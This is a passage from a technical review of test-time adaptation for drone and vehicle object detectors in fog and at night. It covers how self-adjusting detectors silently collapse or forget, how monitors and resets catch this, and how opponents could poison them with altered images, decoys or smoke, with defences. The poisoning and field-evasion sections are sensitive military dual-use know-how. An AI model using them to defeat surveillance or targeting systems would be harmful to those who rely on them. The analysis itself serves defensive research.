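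Source-only scores are missing for real haze and for night, so we can't tell how much adaptation helped in those conditions. The best method beat the next best by only 0.4 points in real haze and 0.7 at night. Chen and colleagues report scores by dataset, not by type of weather, and otherwise give only examples. In an example with snow and fog, every method missed the buses, which had snow on them. The detector also did much worse when the drone flew very low, because most of its training pictures showed vehicles from medium or high altitude. A unit that changes its flying height may need to adapt the detector to altitude as well as weather.

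### Night pictures from drones

Aerial detectors still need night pictures in training, even when they have a thermal camera. *Tri-Modal Fusion Transformers for UAV-based Object Detection* (2026) combines an ordinary camera with a thermal camera and an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel, and compares versions of the detector trained on day pictures, night pictures and both. The day-only version failed to generalise to night, and training on both gave the best overall result.

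Unlabelled night pictures can help somewhat. *FlyAwareV2* (2025) tests adaptation from synthetic to real drone pictures in semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a class instead of drawing boxes. With the best of three adaptation methods in each condition, the mean intersection over union across classes rose from 23.4 to 29.1 at night and from 49.7 to 54.2 by day. The gain was slightly larger at night, but the adapted night score was still far below the unadapted daytime score.

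The closest result for detection during use comes from Wang's pruning method, which more than doubled AP50 on drone footage, but few operators could rely on the resulting detector.

Other night work concerns tracking, in which software follows an object that somebody has already marked. *MATrack* (2025) credits UDAT as the first method to use unsupervised domain adaptation for tracking from drones at night. *Test-Time Selective Adaptation for Cross-Modal UAV Object Tracking with Token Shift* (2026) extends test-time adaptation to tracking from drones across different kinds of image. Because tracking starts from a known target, better tracking does not show that a detector would have found the target in the dark.

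### Finding a drone in a foggy sky

The most recent studies of the second task compare dehazing with training on fog. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of YOLO11 on 80% of a set of 5,834 pictures of drones. In different runs, they replaced none, 30%, 50%, 70% or all of the clear training pictures with foggy versions. They then tested each detector on clear pictures, on pictures with five densities of fog, and on the same foggy pictures after dehazing them with DehazeFormer.

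Fog mainly caused detectors to miss drones, with no comparable rise in false alarms. Dehazing recovered part of the loss for detectors trained only on clear pictures, especially in moderate and heavy fog. Training on foggy pictures recovered more. For detectors trained that way, dehazing made little difference to detection and sometimes lowered the score slightly.

The team also ran the detectors on video and used a tracker, ByteTrack, to link the boxes from frame to frame. The measure was tracking accuracy:

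accuracy = 1 − (missed drones + false alarms + identity switches) ÷ true drones

The score is 1 for perfect tracking and falls below zero if the errors outnumber the drones. The table averages the published scores over four videos and the three detector sizes.

| Training pictures | Clear | Moderate fog | Moderate, dehazed | Heaviest fog | Heaviest, dehazed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clear | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
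| Half foggy | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| All foggy | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

In the heaviest fog, dehazing more than tripled the average accuracy of the clear-trained detectors, but detectors trained on fog did better without any dehazing. Dehazing also failed badly in some cases. In one video, again in the heaviest fog, it lowered the accuracy of the largest clear-trained detector from 0 to −0.58, so dehazing can add errors as well as remove them.

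Fog training also improved tracking in clear weather here. The videos came from a different dataset than the training images, and perhaps training on altered images helped the detectors handle the difference, but four videos are too few to be sure.

Both remedies had an advantage they would lack in practice, because the test fog was generated with the same formula as the training fog for the detectors and the dehazer. That formula needs the distance to the drone, which the team estimated from single pictures. Feng and colleagues found that conventional distance estimates miss small targets, so a tiny drone may be assigned the distance of the sky behind it and given the same fog whether it is near or far.

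### What fog training costs under clear skies

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) directly measured any loss in accuracy from training on fog. They used Anti-UAV300, a set of videos of drones filmed from the ground, with 280,067 labelled boxes in its ordinary colour footage. They trained one YOLOv5m on clear frames and another on an equal mixture of clear and foggy frames. They tested both on 91 separate videos, in clear air and at ten fog levels, and repeated the training three times.

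The table shows average precision over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The second column is calculated from the team's fog formula for a frame 1,920 pixels wide.

| Fog | Light from the centre of the picture that gets through | Clear-trained | Fog-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| Lightest | 11% | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| Fifth level | 2% | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| Heaviest | 0.2% | 0.022 | 0.093 |

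Fog training lowered the score in clear air by 0.052, or 9.1%, and raised it by up to 0.320 in fog. Much of the loss in clear air comes from boxes that fit less tightly, since AP50 there fell only from 0.956 to 0.938. If an operator uses a single detector, the fog-trained one has the better average score when the lightest fog is present more than about 30% of the time, or the fifth level more than about 14%. Where fog is rarer, an operator could keep both detectors and switch between them according to visibility. Pouladi and colleagues also suggest choosing the detector or the dehazing by visibility.

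Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude that detectors lose most of their reliability in light to moderate fog. But their lightest level removes 89% of the light from the centre of the picture, where most of the drones are, so the test includes no light fog. At the heaviest level, even a black drone on a white background would differ from it by about half a brightness level at the centre, which is too little for any training to recover the drone.

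The fog in this study is thickest at the centre of the image and thins towards the corners, regardless of real distances. In a control run with even fog, the clear-trained detector fell from 0.492 at the lightest level to 0.114 at the heaviest, a gentler decline than under the uneven fog. It lost slightly less on small drones than on large ones (96.0% against 97.5%), while the fog-trained detector lost more on small drones (86.8% against 76.9%). Neither result tests the slant-distance argument, because distant drones got no more fog than near ones.

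Both studies added fog to images that already had labels, so neither tested adaptation to unlabelled foggy images. Foggy Drone Teacher, a 2025 teacher-student method that Pouladi's team describes, addresses that problem for drones, but apparently with only one density of synthetic fog.

### Infrared targets across sensors

Infrared cameras work in the dark, but detectors transfer poorly between them because sensors differ in brightness and noise. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) name scarce training data and transfer between settings as two of the three main challenges in *Deep Learning based Infrared Small Object Segmentation*. Even unlabelled long-distance infrared images are hard to get, which limits adaptation methods that depend on them.

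Simply pooling training data from several sensors can make a detector perform worse. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection*, using 739 infrared pictures of drones and two existing datasets. Training one network, UIU-Net, on all three sets instead of one raised its false alarms on the drone pictures from 103 to 2,929 per million pixels.

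Lu's team made three changes to the pooled training. They matched the average brightness of the datasets, pasted targets into similar-looking backgrounds, and trained the network to produce the same features with and without added noise. On the drone pictures, the share of targets found rose from 94.3% to 96.8%, and false alarms fell from 53.6 to 5.4 per million pixels, or from about 12 false pixels per picture to one. On one of the other datasets, false alarms fell only from 15.5 to 14.1 per million. The network trained on all three datasets, so the results show that a network can learn from several known sensors together, but not how well it would do on a new one.

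### Real weather and military targets

None of these studies reports testing adaptation on a military system in real weather. The closest evidence comes from HazyDet's pictures of real fog. Three of its authors work at the Army Engineering University in China, but its labels cover only civilian classes, and the 200 real test pictures contain 142 trucks and 179 buses. A military user would need labelled pictures of its own targets, taken from its own drones at their usual heights and angles, to find out whether adaptation helps.

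## Whether a self-adjusting detector can fail unnoticed

A detector that adapts in use has no human labels to reveal a decline, and it keeps returning boxes with scores. It can therefore get worse unnoticed, even if nobody is trying to mislead it.

The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes two main risks. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which repeated updates erase what a model learned in training. The other is error accumulation, in which early mistakes distort later updates. At worst, the model collapses and gives the same few answers for every input. Most of the research the survey covers concerns classifiers, so there is less evidence about detectors.

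### How a common class takes over

Entropy minimisation trains weights that all objects share, so an update driven by nine cars also changes the scores of the truck beside them.

In an invented example, s is the raw score for "car" minus the raw score for "truck". Every picture shows nine dim cars with s = 1 and one dim truck with s = −1. The detector is right about all ten, with 73% confidence in each. Adaptation trains a single number, b, which starts at zero and is added to s for every object. Each update follows from the entropy derivative given earlier:

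b ← b + η × mean of [(s + b) × p × (1 − p)]

Here p is the current probability of "car" and η is the step size, set to 2. In the first update, each car contributes 0.197 and the truck contributes −0.197. The mean is (9 × 0.197 − 0.197) ÷ 10, or 0.157, so b rises to 0.31.

| Updates | b | "Car" probability for the cars | "Car" probability for the truck | Correct | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
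| 0 | 0 | 73% | 27% | 10 of 10 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 79% | 34% | 10 of 10 | 78% |
| 3 | 1.06 | 89% | 52% | 9 of 10 | 85% |
| 5 | 1.78 | 94% | 69% | 9 of 10 | 92% |
| 10 | 3.00 | 98% | 88% | 9 of 10 | 97% |

After three updates the detector labels the truck a car, and from then on the truck also pushes b upwards. Mean confidence rises throughout, although accuracy has fallen. If the vehicle carrying the detector then drives into a depot full of similar trucks, the detector will label each one a car with 88% confidence, and further updates will strengthen the error.

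Real detectors train many more weights, and clear objects keep their correct labels longer. A truck that started at s = −5 would still be labeled "truck" after ten updates. But nine cars to one truck is not an extreme ratio, since BDD100K's clear-day training pictures have about 19 cars per truck. Where the most common answer is "background", the operator could see what looks like an empty road.

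Bad weather adds to the danger. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) reports that entropy minimisation raises confidence faster as image corruption gets worse.

### Slow decline in fog and lost skill in clear weather

Detectors can also get slowly worse under methods that don't minimise entropy. Song and colleagues tested detectors on KITTI images with artificial fog, raising visibility from 50 to 75 to 150 metres, and repeated this sequence ten times without resetting the detectors. The table gives AP50 at 150 metres. ActMAD trains all the detector's weights to bring its features back towards their training averages. WHW, from *What, How, and When Should Object Detectors Update* (2023), trains only small added modules.

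| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| ActMAD | 64.7 | 61.0 | 54.1 | 46.7 |
| WHW | 65.5 | 68.4 | 68.3 | 55.0 |
| CD-Buffer | 69.9 | 70.7 | 68.0 | 63.5 |

ActMAD began 14 points above the unadapted detector and ended almost four points below it. WHW looked stable until round 5 and then lost 13 points, so a short trial would have missed the problem. An average would also have hidden ActMAD's decline, because its mean score over these four rounds and all three fog densities was 48.3, compared with 34.2 without adaptation. In round 10, ActMAD was still 13 points ahead in the thickest fog. It fell behind in the lightest fog, where the unadapted detector was already fairly good.

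Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Adaptation*, measured forgetting directly. They took a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO's everyday photographs through 15 kinds of image corruption, then tested it on clean photographs again. The averages below come from the scores for each corruption, because the published averages include the clean photographs for only some methods.

| Method | Average over 15 corruptions | Clean photographs afterwards |
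|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 15.5 | 44.2 |
| DUA | 15.9 | 44.1 |
| ActMAD | 10.5 | 34.3 |
| Teacher and student | 14.5 | 40.3 |
| SKIP | 20.9 | 41.8 |
| Li's method | 21.6 | 42.4 |

ActMAD lost almost ten points on clean photographs and did worse on corrupted ones than a detector with no adaptation. The gains from Li's method and SKIP came with a loss of about two points on clean photographs.

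DUA, which only updates the normalisation statistics, seems safe in this test but was not on SHIFT's simulated driving scenes. There it raised the score in fog from 19.7 to 27.7, but in clear weather, the last condition in the sequence, it scored 21.1, compared with 45.6 without adaptation. A drone's detector that adapts this way could improve in fog and then miss vehicles in plain view when the drone reached clear weather.

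### Consecutive frames show the same objects

Most tests of adaptation shuffle their images, but a camera delivers many views of the same few objects in a row. In *ADVMEM*, Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects errors. They cropped the tracked objects from a video collection, producing about 220,000 pictures of 23,000 objects in 21 classes. Then they heavily corrupted the pictures and adapted a classifier in batches of 64. In the first test, each picture showed a different object, and the order was random. In the second, all the pictures of one object arrived together. In the third, objects of the same class also arrived in bursts. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

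| Method | Shuffled pictures | Tracked objects | Tracked objects in class bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 62.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Tent | 46.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| SHOT-IM | 39.3% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| RoTTA | 53.4% | 51.3% | 79.3% |

SHOT-IM was the best method on shuffled pictures and the worst on tracked ones. If the 21 classes were equally common, a model that always gave the same answer would be wrong 95% of the time, so Tent and SHOT-IM had practically collapsed. An unadapted model's error should stay near 62%, because the order of the pictures cannot affect it. All three methods therefore made the model less accurate than no adaptation when classes came in bursts.

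RoTTA did better on tracked objects because it learns from a small store of past images, balanced by class. Giving Tent and SHOT-IM the same kind of store barely helped when the store started empty. Alhuwaider and colleagues then filled it in advance with artificial images that the model assigned to each class. This lowered SHOT-IM's error from 93.4% to 48.9% on tracked objects, but only from 93.6% to 91.7% when classes came in bursts.

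Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, found a similar effect with PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Their adapted classifier recomputed its normalisation statistics and averaged its predictions for each image and its mirror image. It worked well when the classes were mixed, but when the pictures arrived one class at a time, its accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged model.

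These tests used classifiers on pictures of single objects. A detector sees several objects and much background in each frame, which may weaken the effect. But a convoy of similar trucks on a long road closely resembles the burst test.

### Why confidence and calibration mislead

Entropy minimisation trains a detector to be more confident without checking whether its answers are right, so a failing detector may not show the drop in confidence that an operator might expect. *InsCal*, which adapts detectors that take text prompts, reports that forcing high confidence on wrong predictions makes the detectors' calibration worse.

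In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked a classifier's calibration error while Tent adapted it to small images with one type of noise. Although the conditions stayed constant, the error rose steadily to about three times its initial level. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by one fixed number, which engineers choose using labelled images. That number is no longer suitable once the model or the weather changes.

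Their alternative, SICL, slightly changes the contrast and brightness of the model's early features several times and counts how often the answer stays the same. If 14 of 20 altered versions still give "truck", the confidence is 0.7, before a correction for possible collapse. SICL lowered calibration error by an average of 13 percentage points compared with conventional methods. It can't repair a collapsed model, which Nam and colleagues say needs adaptation rather than calibration.

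A poorly calibrated model can still be accurate. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that calibration error tends to rise as adapted classifiers become more accurate than the original. An alarm based on calibration alone could therefore stop a useful adaptation.

Calibration error also doesn't account for the objects a detector misses, because it is computed only on the boxes the detector returns. Suppose a scene holds 120 vehicles and a detector returns 100 boxes, each with a confidence of 0.9, of which 90 are right. After a bad adaptation, it returns 60 boxes, each with a confidence of 0.95, of which 57 are right. Calibration error is zero both times and average confidence has risen, but the share of vehicles found has fallen from 75% to 48%.

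### Returning to the approved weights

A reset replaces the adapted weights with the approved ones. It needs only a stored copy of the original model, and it undoes forgetting, accumulated errors and collapse. Resetting ActMAD after every round in Song's test would probably have kept it near its first-round scores.

Of the detection methods described earlier, two use resets. VLOD-TTA resets after every image, and AMROD resets some of its weights after every update. A longer interval between resets lets the detector learn more but leaves more time for damage. In the invented example, the detector lost the truck after three updates, so a reset every 1,000 images would restore its ability to detect the truck only briefly. A reset also discards whatever the detector has learned about the current weather. At night, it restores a detector that may have performed poorly in the dark from the start.

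Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting*, try to reset only when necessary. Their method, SEGA, is for classifiers that receive one image at a time and keep no past images. No other images in the batch can balance an unusual one, so errors can build up over thousands of updates. SEGA works as follows:

1. The software hides about a tenth of the image, then about a fifth, and measures the entropy of the prediction each time.
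2. It averages the size of the two changes in entropy. If entropy goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 1.1, the average change, or sensitivity, is 0.45.
3. It skips the update for roughly the least sensitive 20% of images, which have little to teach the model.
4. After at least 50 images, it resets the model if the running average of sensitivity exceeds seven times its lowest value so far.

SEGA's error was 37.1% on ImageNet-C, a large set of artificially corrupted photographs. About 10% of its predictions had high enough entropy to count as unreliable, compared with 20% for SAR, an earlier method with its own reset rule. The team had tuned SEGA's settings on ImageNet-C, so that result may be optimistic.

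The trigger relies on the observation that sensitivity tends to rise as a model drifts. But a fully collapsed model that answered "car" no matter which part of the picture the software hid would have low sensitivity and might never trigger a reset. A detector would also need a different test, since hiding a tenth of a picture could completely cover several distant vehicles.

### Running the approved model alongside

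Engineers can keep the adapted model in use, run a frozen copy of the original next to it, and compare their answers. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) does this with classifiers that learn from images and text, including cases where both versions give the same answer with different confidence. If the original's confidence in "truck" is 0.6 and the adapted model's is 0.9 on the same picture, the increase comes from the update and may be unjustified.

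Disagreement between the frozen and adapted detectors doesn't show which is right. At night, a usefully adapted detector should find vehicles that the frozen one misses, so the two will disagree most where adaptation is most needed. A high-confidence box from the frozen detector with no matching box from the adapted one is a more specific warning of failure. If both miss a vehicle, comparing them won't expose the error. Running two detectors also takes more computing power.

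GAIN, from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Correction Helps*, uses a frozen classifier as the starting point for every answer. The software keeps running averages of the features of recent images in each class and uses them to propose a correction. It then combines the two predictions:

final probability ∝ (frozen probability)^(1 − λ) × (proposed probability)^λ

λ sets how far the correction replaces the frozen model's prediction, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the frozen model gives "car" 0.6 and "truck" 0.4, and the correction gives them 0.2 and 0.8, a λ of 0.5 results in 0.38 for "car" and 0.62 for "truck". GAIN chooses λ for each image by estimating how much the correction would improve the prediction, allowing for uncertainty in the averages.

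GAIN reached 61.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C, with calibration close to that of the frozen model. Its weights never change, so they can't drift, but its running averages can go wrong because they depend on its own unlabelled predictions. Zhang and colleagues note that the estimated gain is not a guaranteed minimum. GAIN limits harmful corrections but gives no warning when the frozen model is failing. They tested it only on classifiers, and a detector would also need a rule for boxes that appear in only one prediction.

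### Estimating errors without labels

A risk monitor tries to work out from unlabelled images when a model has become too inaccurate. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, built one for classifiers that change during use:

1. Before fielding, engineers measure the original model's error on labelled images and set a tolerance, such as five percentage points.
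2. On 1,000 labelled images, the software finds the level of uncertainty that best separates wrong answers from right ones. Uncertainty here is 1 minus the highest class probability.
3. In use, it flags every prediction above that level.
4. As the model adapts, it runs the new version on the same 1,000 images and adjusts the level. This matters because methods such as Tent lower uncertainty everywhere.
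5. It raises an alarm when the lowest plausible error exceeds the original error plus the tolerance.

Leaving out a scaling factor and the allowance for small samples, the lower limit is

error so far ≥ share flagged in use − share flagged on the labelled images despite being right

If the software flags 45% of predictions in use, and 10% of the labelled predictions were flagged but correct, the error in use is at least 35%. This is enough for an alarm, because it exceeds 25%, the original error of 20% plus a tolerance of five points.

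On ImageNet-C with severe noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for all the adaptation methods tested. It raised none on undamaged images or on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. The team also forced Tent to collapse by making its updates far too large, and the monitor detected this soon after the model began giving the same answer for every input. The monitor failed under severe noise with methods that adapt only the last layer, until the team replaced uncertainty with a different measure.

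The monitor limits the chance of a false alarm, to 20% in these tests, but it may miss some failures. The lower limit is valid only if uncertainty still separates right from wrong answers well enough, and checking this requires labels from the field. The guarantee also assumes that images are independent, which consecutive video frames are not.

Averaging over the whole run can also delay an alarm. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of the first 9,000 images and 60% of those after. Even if every error were known, the running average would take another 1,286 images to pass 25%. Restarting the average regularly would shorten the delay, but each restart leaves fewer images to draw a conclusion from.

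Schirmer and colleagues tested only classifiers. A detector reports no uncertainty for a vehicle it misses, so a monitor that uses only the returned boxes would overlook the most serious failures. The same mathematics could in principle track the share of vehicles missed, but it would need another signal that rises when a vehicle goes undetected.

### Checking against a few labelled pictures

Labels can reveal errors that confidence scores don't show. PORTAL, the method in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, uses a few labels to choose between the unchanged classifier and adapted versions of it. For each batch, a person labels some of the pictures, the software compares all the versions on them, and the version that appears best classifies the rest. Labelling stops when more labels could not change the choice or would not be worth collecting.

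When PACS pictures arrived one class at a time, PORTAL scored 51.3%, compared with 22.6% for the adapted classifier. That was only 0.4 points above the unchanged classifier, so the labels mainly prevented harm. In a test where adaptation helped some batches and hurt others, always using the adapted version lowered the score by 5.8 points, while using three labels per batch to choose a version raised it by 2.3. That took 2,448 labels over 816 batches. On VLCS, another set of photographs, the adapted version scored 11.3 points below the unchanged one, and choosing between them scored 0.35 below it.

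The labelled pictures must also resemble the rest. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the chance of choosing the worse of two versions:

chance = Φ(−√m × (Δ + b) ÷ σ)

Here m is the number of labels, Δ is the better version's true advantage, b is the bias from unrepresentative pictures, σ is the spread of individual results and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the adapted version is better by 0.05, but the choice of pictures biases the comparison towards the original by 0.08, and σ is 0.5. The chance of choosing the wrong version is 62% with 25 labels and 88% with 400, because extra labels reduce the random error but not the bias. An operator who labels only the clearest frames could introduce this kind of bias.

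PORTAL has been tested only on classifiers. Using it with a detector would require someone to draw a box around every object in each chosen frame, including any the detector missed, and a vehicle without a data link has nobody to do this.

Such a vehicle could instead carry labelled pictures from before the mission and regularly test the adapted detector on them, without learning from them. Clear-day pictures would have revealed DUA's fall from 45.6 to 21.1 on SHIFT and would reveal most cases of collapse, but they can't show whether the detector still finds vehicles in the current fog. Labelled pictures from earlier foggy nights would be a better check, if they include enough of the vehicles that matter.

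## Whether an opponent can steer a self-adjusting detector

An opponent can fool a frozen detector by changing the scene. A net or a painted pattern may hide a truck, but the model stays the same and processes the next image as it would have otherwise. A detector that adapts in use learns from its images, so an opponent who controls part of the scene may also affect its results on later images that contain nothing suspicious. This is a form of poisoning, which means feeding a learning system inputs chosen to make it learn something wrong.

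Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, describe two ways an opponent can steer a self-adjusting detector. The quicker way is to shift the normalisation statistics. In the earlier fog example, a channel had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, so a car's edge with a value of 10 came out as a clear signal of 2. If an opponent's images now supply a tenth of the channel's values, all of them 16, the mean rises to 7 and the standard deviation to about 3.5. The car's edge then comes out as only 0.85, although the car itself has not changed. The opponent can also influence the weight updates, which last until later updates or a reset undo them.

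Wu and colleagues note that methods avoid this risk if they predict each image independently. VLOD-TTA comes close, since it resets after every image. AMROD also takes one image at a time but keeps most of its updates, so a poisoned image could still affect the next. If a method recomputes its statistics from a single frame, a decoy in one corner could also weaken the signal from a truck in another.

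### What the attacker has to know and control

How dangerous this looks depends on what a study lets the attacker know and control:

- *The current weights and the other images.* Wu's attacker knows the model's weights just before it adapts and can view every image in the batch, as a malicious insider might.
- *A similar model.* Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, assume an attacker who knows the adaptation method and has trained a substitute model on similar images. This attacker never sees the real model's weights or answers.
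- *The original weights.* Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, give the attacker the model as it was before adaptation, plus its answers to the attacker's own images. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, also provide the original weights but keep the adaptation method secret.
- *Only the physical scene.* An opponent in the field can place objects, paint or smoke in front of the camera. None of these four studies tested this case.

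All four studies attacked image classifiers, not detectors, and all used altered digital files. The setting is mostly an online service where many users, including the attacker, send images to one shared model. A drone's detector normally gets its images from the drone's own camera, so an opponent would have to place the attack physically in the camera's view.

### From general damage to chosen targets

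In January 2023, Wu's team showed that a few attack images could change a model's prediction on an untouched image in the same batch. With 10 attack images in a batch of 200 from ImageNet-C, the model gave a chosen image the attacker's label in 93% to 99% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. Another version of the attack, aimed at all the untouched images, raised Tent's error on them from 45% to 75% with 20 attack images in the batch. When the team disguised 20 attack images as ordinary snow or fog, the attack still succeeded in 64% to 84% of trials.

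Cong and colleagues followed in August 2023 with attacks that needed far less knowledge and aimed only to lower accuracy. The attacks worked against all four methods tested. DUA, which updates only the normalisation statistics, was especially fragile. Ten attack images cut one model's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 76% to 42%, and the attacker didn't need a substitute model because random noise was enough. Tent was harder to damage. It took 40 batches of 200 attack images to lower its accuracy in artificial fog by 12.5 percentage points.

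The damage to DUA did not last. After 500 attack images, 500 clean ones brought its accuracy on blurred pictures back to 66%, about its normal level. When the attack images came last, accuracy was 44%. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that the models inevitably recover, and they leave the question of lasting damage to future work.

Su and colleagues argued in 2024 that such studies had exaggerated the danger, because an outsider can't normally read weights that change with every batch or see other people's images. Under their stricter rules, Wu's attack raised Tent's error on small corrupted pictures only from 20% to 26%, and Cong's raised it to 34%. The team then designed stronger attacks under the same rules. The table gives the error on untouched images without an attack and under the most damaging attack, out of seven tried on the small pictures and five on ImageNet-C. CoTTA is a teacher-student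 method with slow weight averaging, and ROID keeps blending the adapted weights with the original ones.

| Adaptation | Small pictures, no attack | Small pictures, attacked | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 44% | 82% | 82% |
| Tent | 20% | 74% | 63% | 78% |
| SAR | 19% | 27% | 61% | 73% |
| CoTTA | 16% | 18% | 63% | 69% |
| ROID | 16% | 19% | 53% | 60% |

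On ImageNet-C, every adapted model was still more accurate under attack than the unadapted one. On the small images, Tent under attack was much less accurate than no adaptation, while CoTTA and ROID lost little accuracy. The test conditions favored the attacker, who poisoned half of all images and could change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range, which may be easy to see.

Nguyen and Nguyen (May 2026) tested a more worrying attack. Earlier targeted attacks pulled many similar images towards the same wrong label, and an operator might notice the sudden excess of one class. The new attack tries to change the label only for images that carry a chosen marking, such as a small patch, so that the other results look normal. It raised the share of marked images given the attacker's label from under 4% to between 67% and 97%, depending on the images, the marking and the adaptation method.

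The mix of predicted labels stayed close to normal, but two other measures that need no labelled data changed. One is based on entropy, and the other on whether an altered copy of an image gets the same prediction. The study did not test monitors that look for drift over time or for unusual internal features, so it does not show that a well-monitored system would miss the attack.

The attack's success rate also depended heavily on the attacker's share of the images, which was half of every batch in the main tests. When the share varied at random between 10% and 50%, the success rate averaged about 60%, and when it was usually near 10%, the rate fell to about 38%. With Tent and the patch, the rate rose with the severity of image corruption, from 72% at the mildest level to 86% at the worst. A model may therefore be easiest to poison in heavy fog, when adaptation is most useful.

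Nguyen and Nguyen assume that a real sticker on an object could serve as the marking. Their software added the marking to the image files in the same form every time, but a sticker on a truck appears at different sizes, angles and brightness levels as the camera moves.

### Defences and what they cost

**Robust statistics.** Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, replace the mean in the normalisation step with the median. If an attacker controls m of n values and sets each one L above the honest mean, the overall mean moves by

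shift = (m ÷ n) × L

and L has no upper limit. The median stays within the range of the honest values as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of them. In the fog example it would be about 6.3 instead of 7, if the honest values follow a bell curve.

MedBN measures the spread with an ordinary average, because using a median for that as well lowered accuracy substantially. An attacker can therefore still inflate the spread. In the example, the car's edge would be about 1.0, a little better than 0.85 but only half of the original 2. MedBN lowered the success rate of the 2026 attack by 5 to 16 points, to between 72% and 84%. The attacker supplied exactly half of each batch in that test, so the median's guarantee did not apply.

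Wu's team instead blended the new statistics with those from training, which an attacker in the field can't change. Giving the training statistics 60% of the weight, and starting from a model trained to resist altered images, cut the attack's success rate to about 20% when 20 of 200 images were attack images. Accuracy without an attack barely fell, but the team warns that an attacker with more images may still succeed.

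Some methods filter out images on which the model has low confidence, so that it doesn't learn from them. This fails when the attack images produce confident predictions. In a test by Park and colleagues, malicious images made up 20% of the data before filtering and at least 15% afterwards. In the 2026 study, the model also classified the attack images more confidently than the benign ones.

**Limits on weight changes.** Su and colleagues added defences to plain entropy minimisation one at a time and tested them against two attacks, one that makes the model confidently wrong and another that makes it unsure. The table shows the error on small images the attacker did not alter, which was 44% without adaptation.

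| Defences | Confident attack | Unsure attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 74% |
| Filtering | 46% | 36% |
| Filtering and altered copies of each image | 24% | 20% |
| The same with slow weight averaging | 20% | 20% |
| The same with random partial resets | 20% | 20% |

Training the model to give the same answer on altered copies helped most against the confident attack. Slow averaging limits the effect of any one update, but it probably also slows the detector's adaptation to real fog. Random resets helped when used alone but added nothing when combined with the other three.

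These results may overstate how well the defences work, because an attacker can adjust too. CoTTA, which combines altered copies, averaging and resets, at first cut the 2026 attack's success rate to about 13%. After a simple change to the attack images, the rate rose to about 41%, even though the attacker had not designed the attack around CoTTA.

Engineers can use adversarial training, which means training the original model on images altered to fool it. When Cong's team did this, their attack no longer lowered the model's accuracy. But the model was less accurate from the start, and each pass through the training data took about 13 times as long. Steps that need less computation, such as compressing the images or reducing their colour depth, didn't stop the attack. In Wu's tests, adversarially trained models resisted small numbers of attack images well, but attacks with 32 such images in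 a batch of 200 still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

In *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Koziak and Guo (2026) blur or otherwise alter each image several times, discard the version that agrees least with the others, and adapt the model to the combined answer. With four altered versions, the model must process five images instead of one. Their classifiers became more resistant to attacks prepared on a similar model. The method depends on the alterations weakening the attack. That is a reasonable assumption for fine noise in a digital file, but a large painted panel would probably survive blurring and appear in all five versions.

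### Decoys and smoke in front of a moving camera

Armies already use decoys, smoke and camouflage, so an opponent could try poisoning without inventing new equipment. An opponent could also cause some of the failures described earlier without knowing anything about the model. Cheap decoy cars could create the imbalance that led the detector to label a truck as a car in the invented example. Smoke would change the normalisation statistics, and Cong's results with random noise suggest that a method like DUA could be vulnerable to a crude disturbance.

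Sustaining an attack is much harder. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second, its camera covers 100 metres of ground along the route, and the detector adapts to one image per second. Each decoy site then appears in five images. To place decoys in half of 200 images, as in the 2024 and 2026 studies, the opponent would need to predict the route correctly and set up 20 sites along four kilometres of it. Each decoy would also fill only part of its image, whereas the attackers in those studies could alter every pixel. Once the drone had passed the decoys, ordinary images might gradually undo the damage, as they did with DUA.

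A drone that hovers over one crossroads, or a fixed camera at a base, is a much easier target because the opponent knows where the camera points and can arrange the scene for hours. The opponent could also time this to end shortly before real vehicles move through the scene, leaving the detector little time to recover.

An opponent could get the model's original weights from a captured drone, which would give it the same knowledge the 2024 and 2026 attackers had. The captured drone would not show how another drone's weights had since changed, so in this respect an adapting model is harder to attack than a frozen one. The opponent would also get little feedback, since it sees only how the drone behaves. In Su's experiments, an attack raised the error of EATA, an adaptation method that filters its updates, to 45% when the attacker could use the model's answers and to 23% when it could not.

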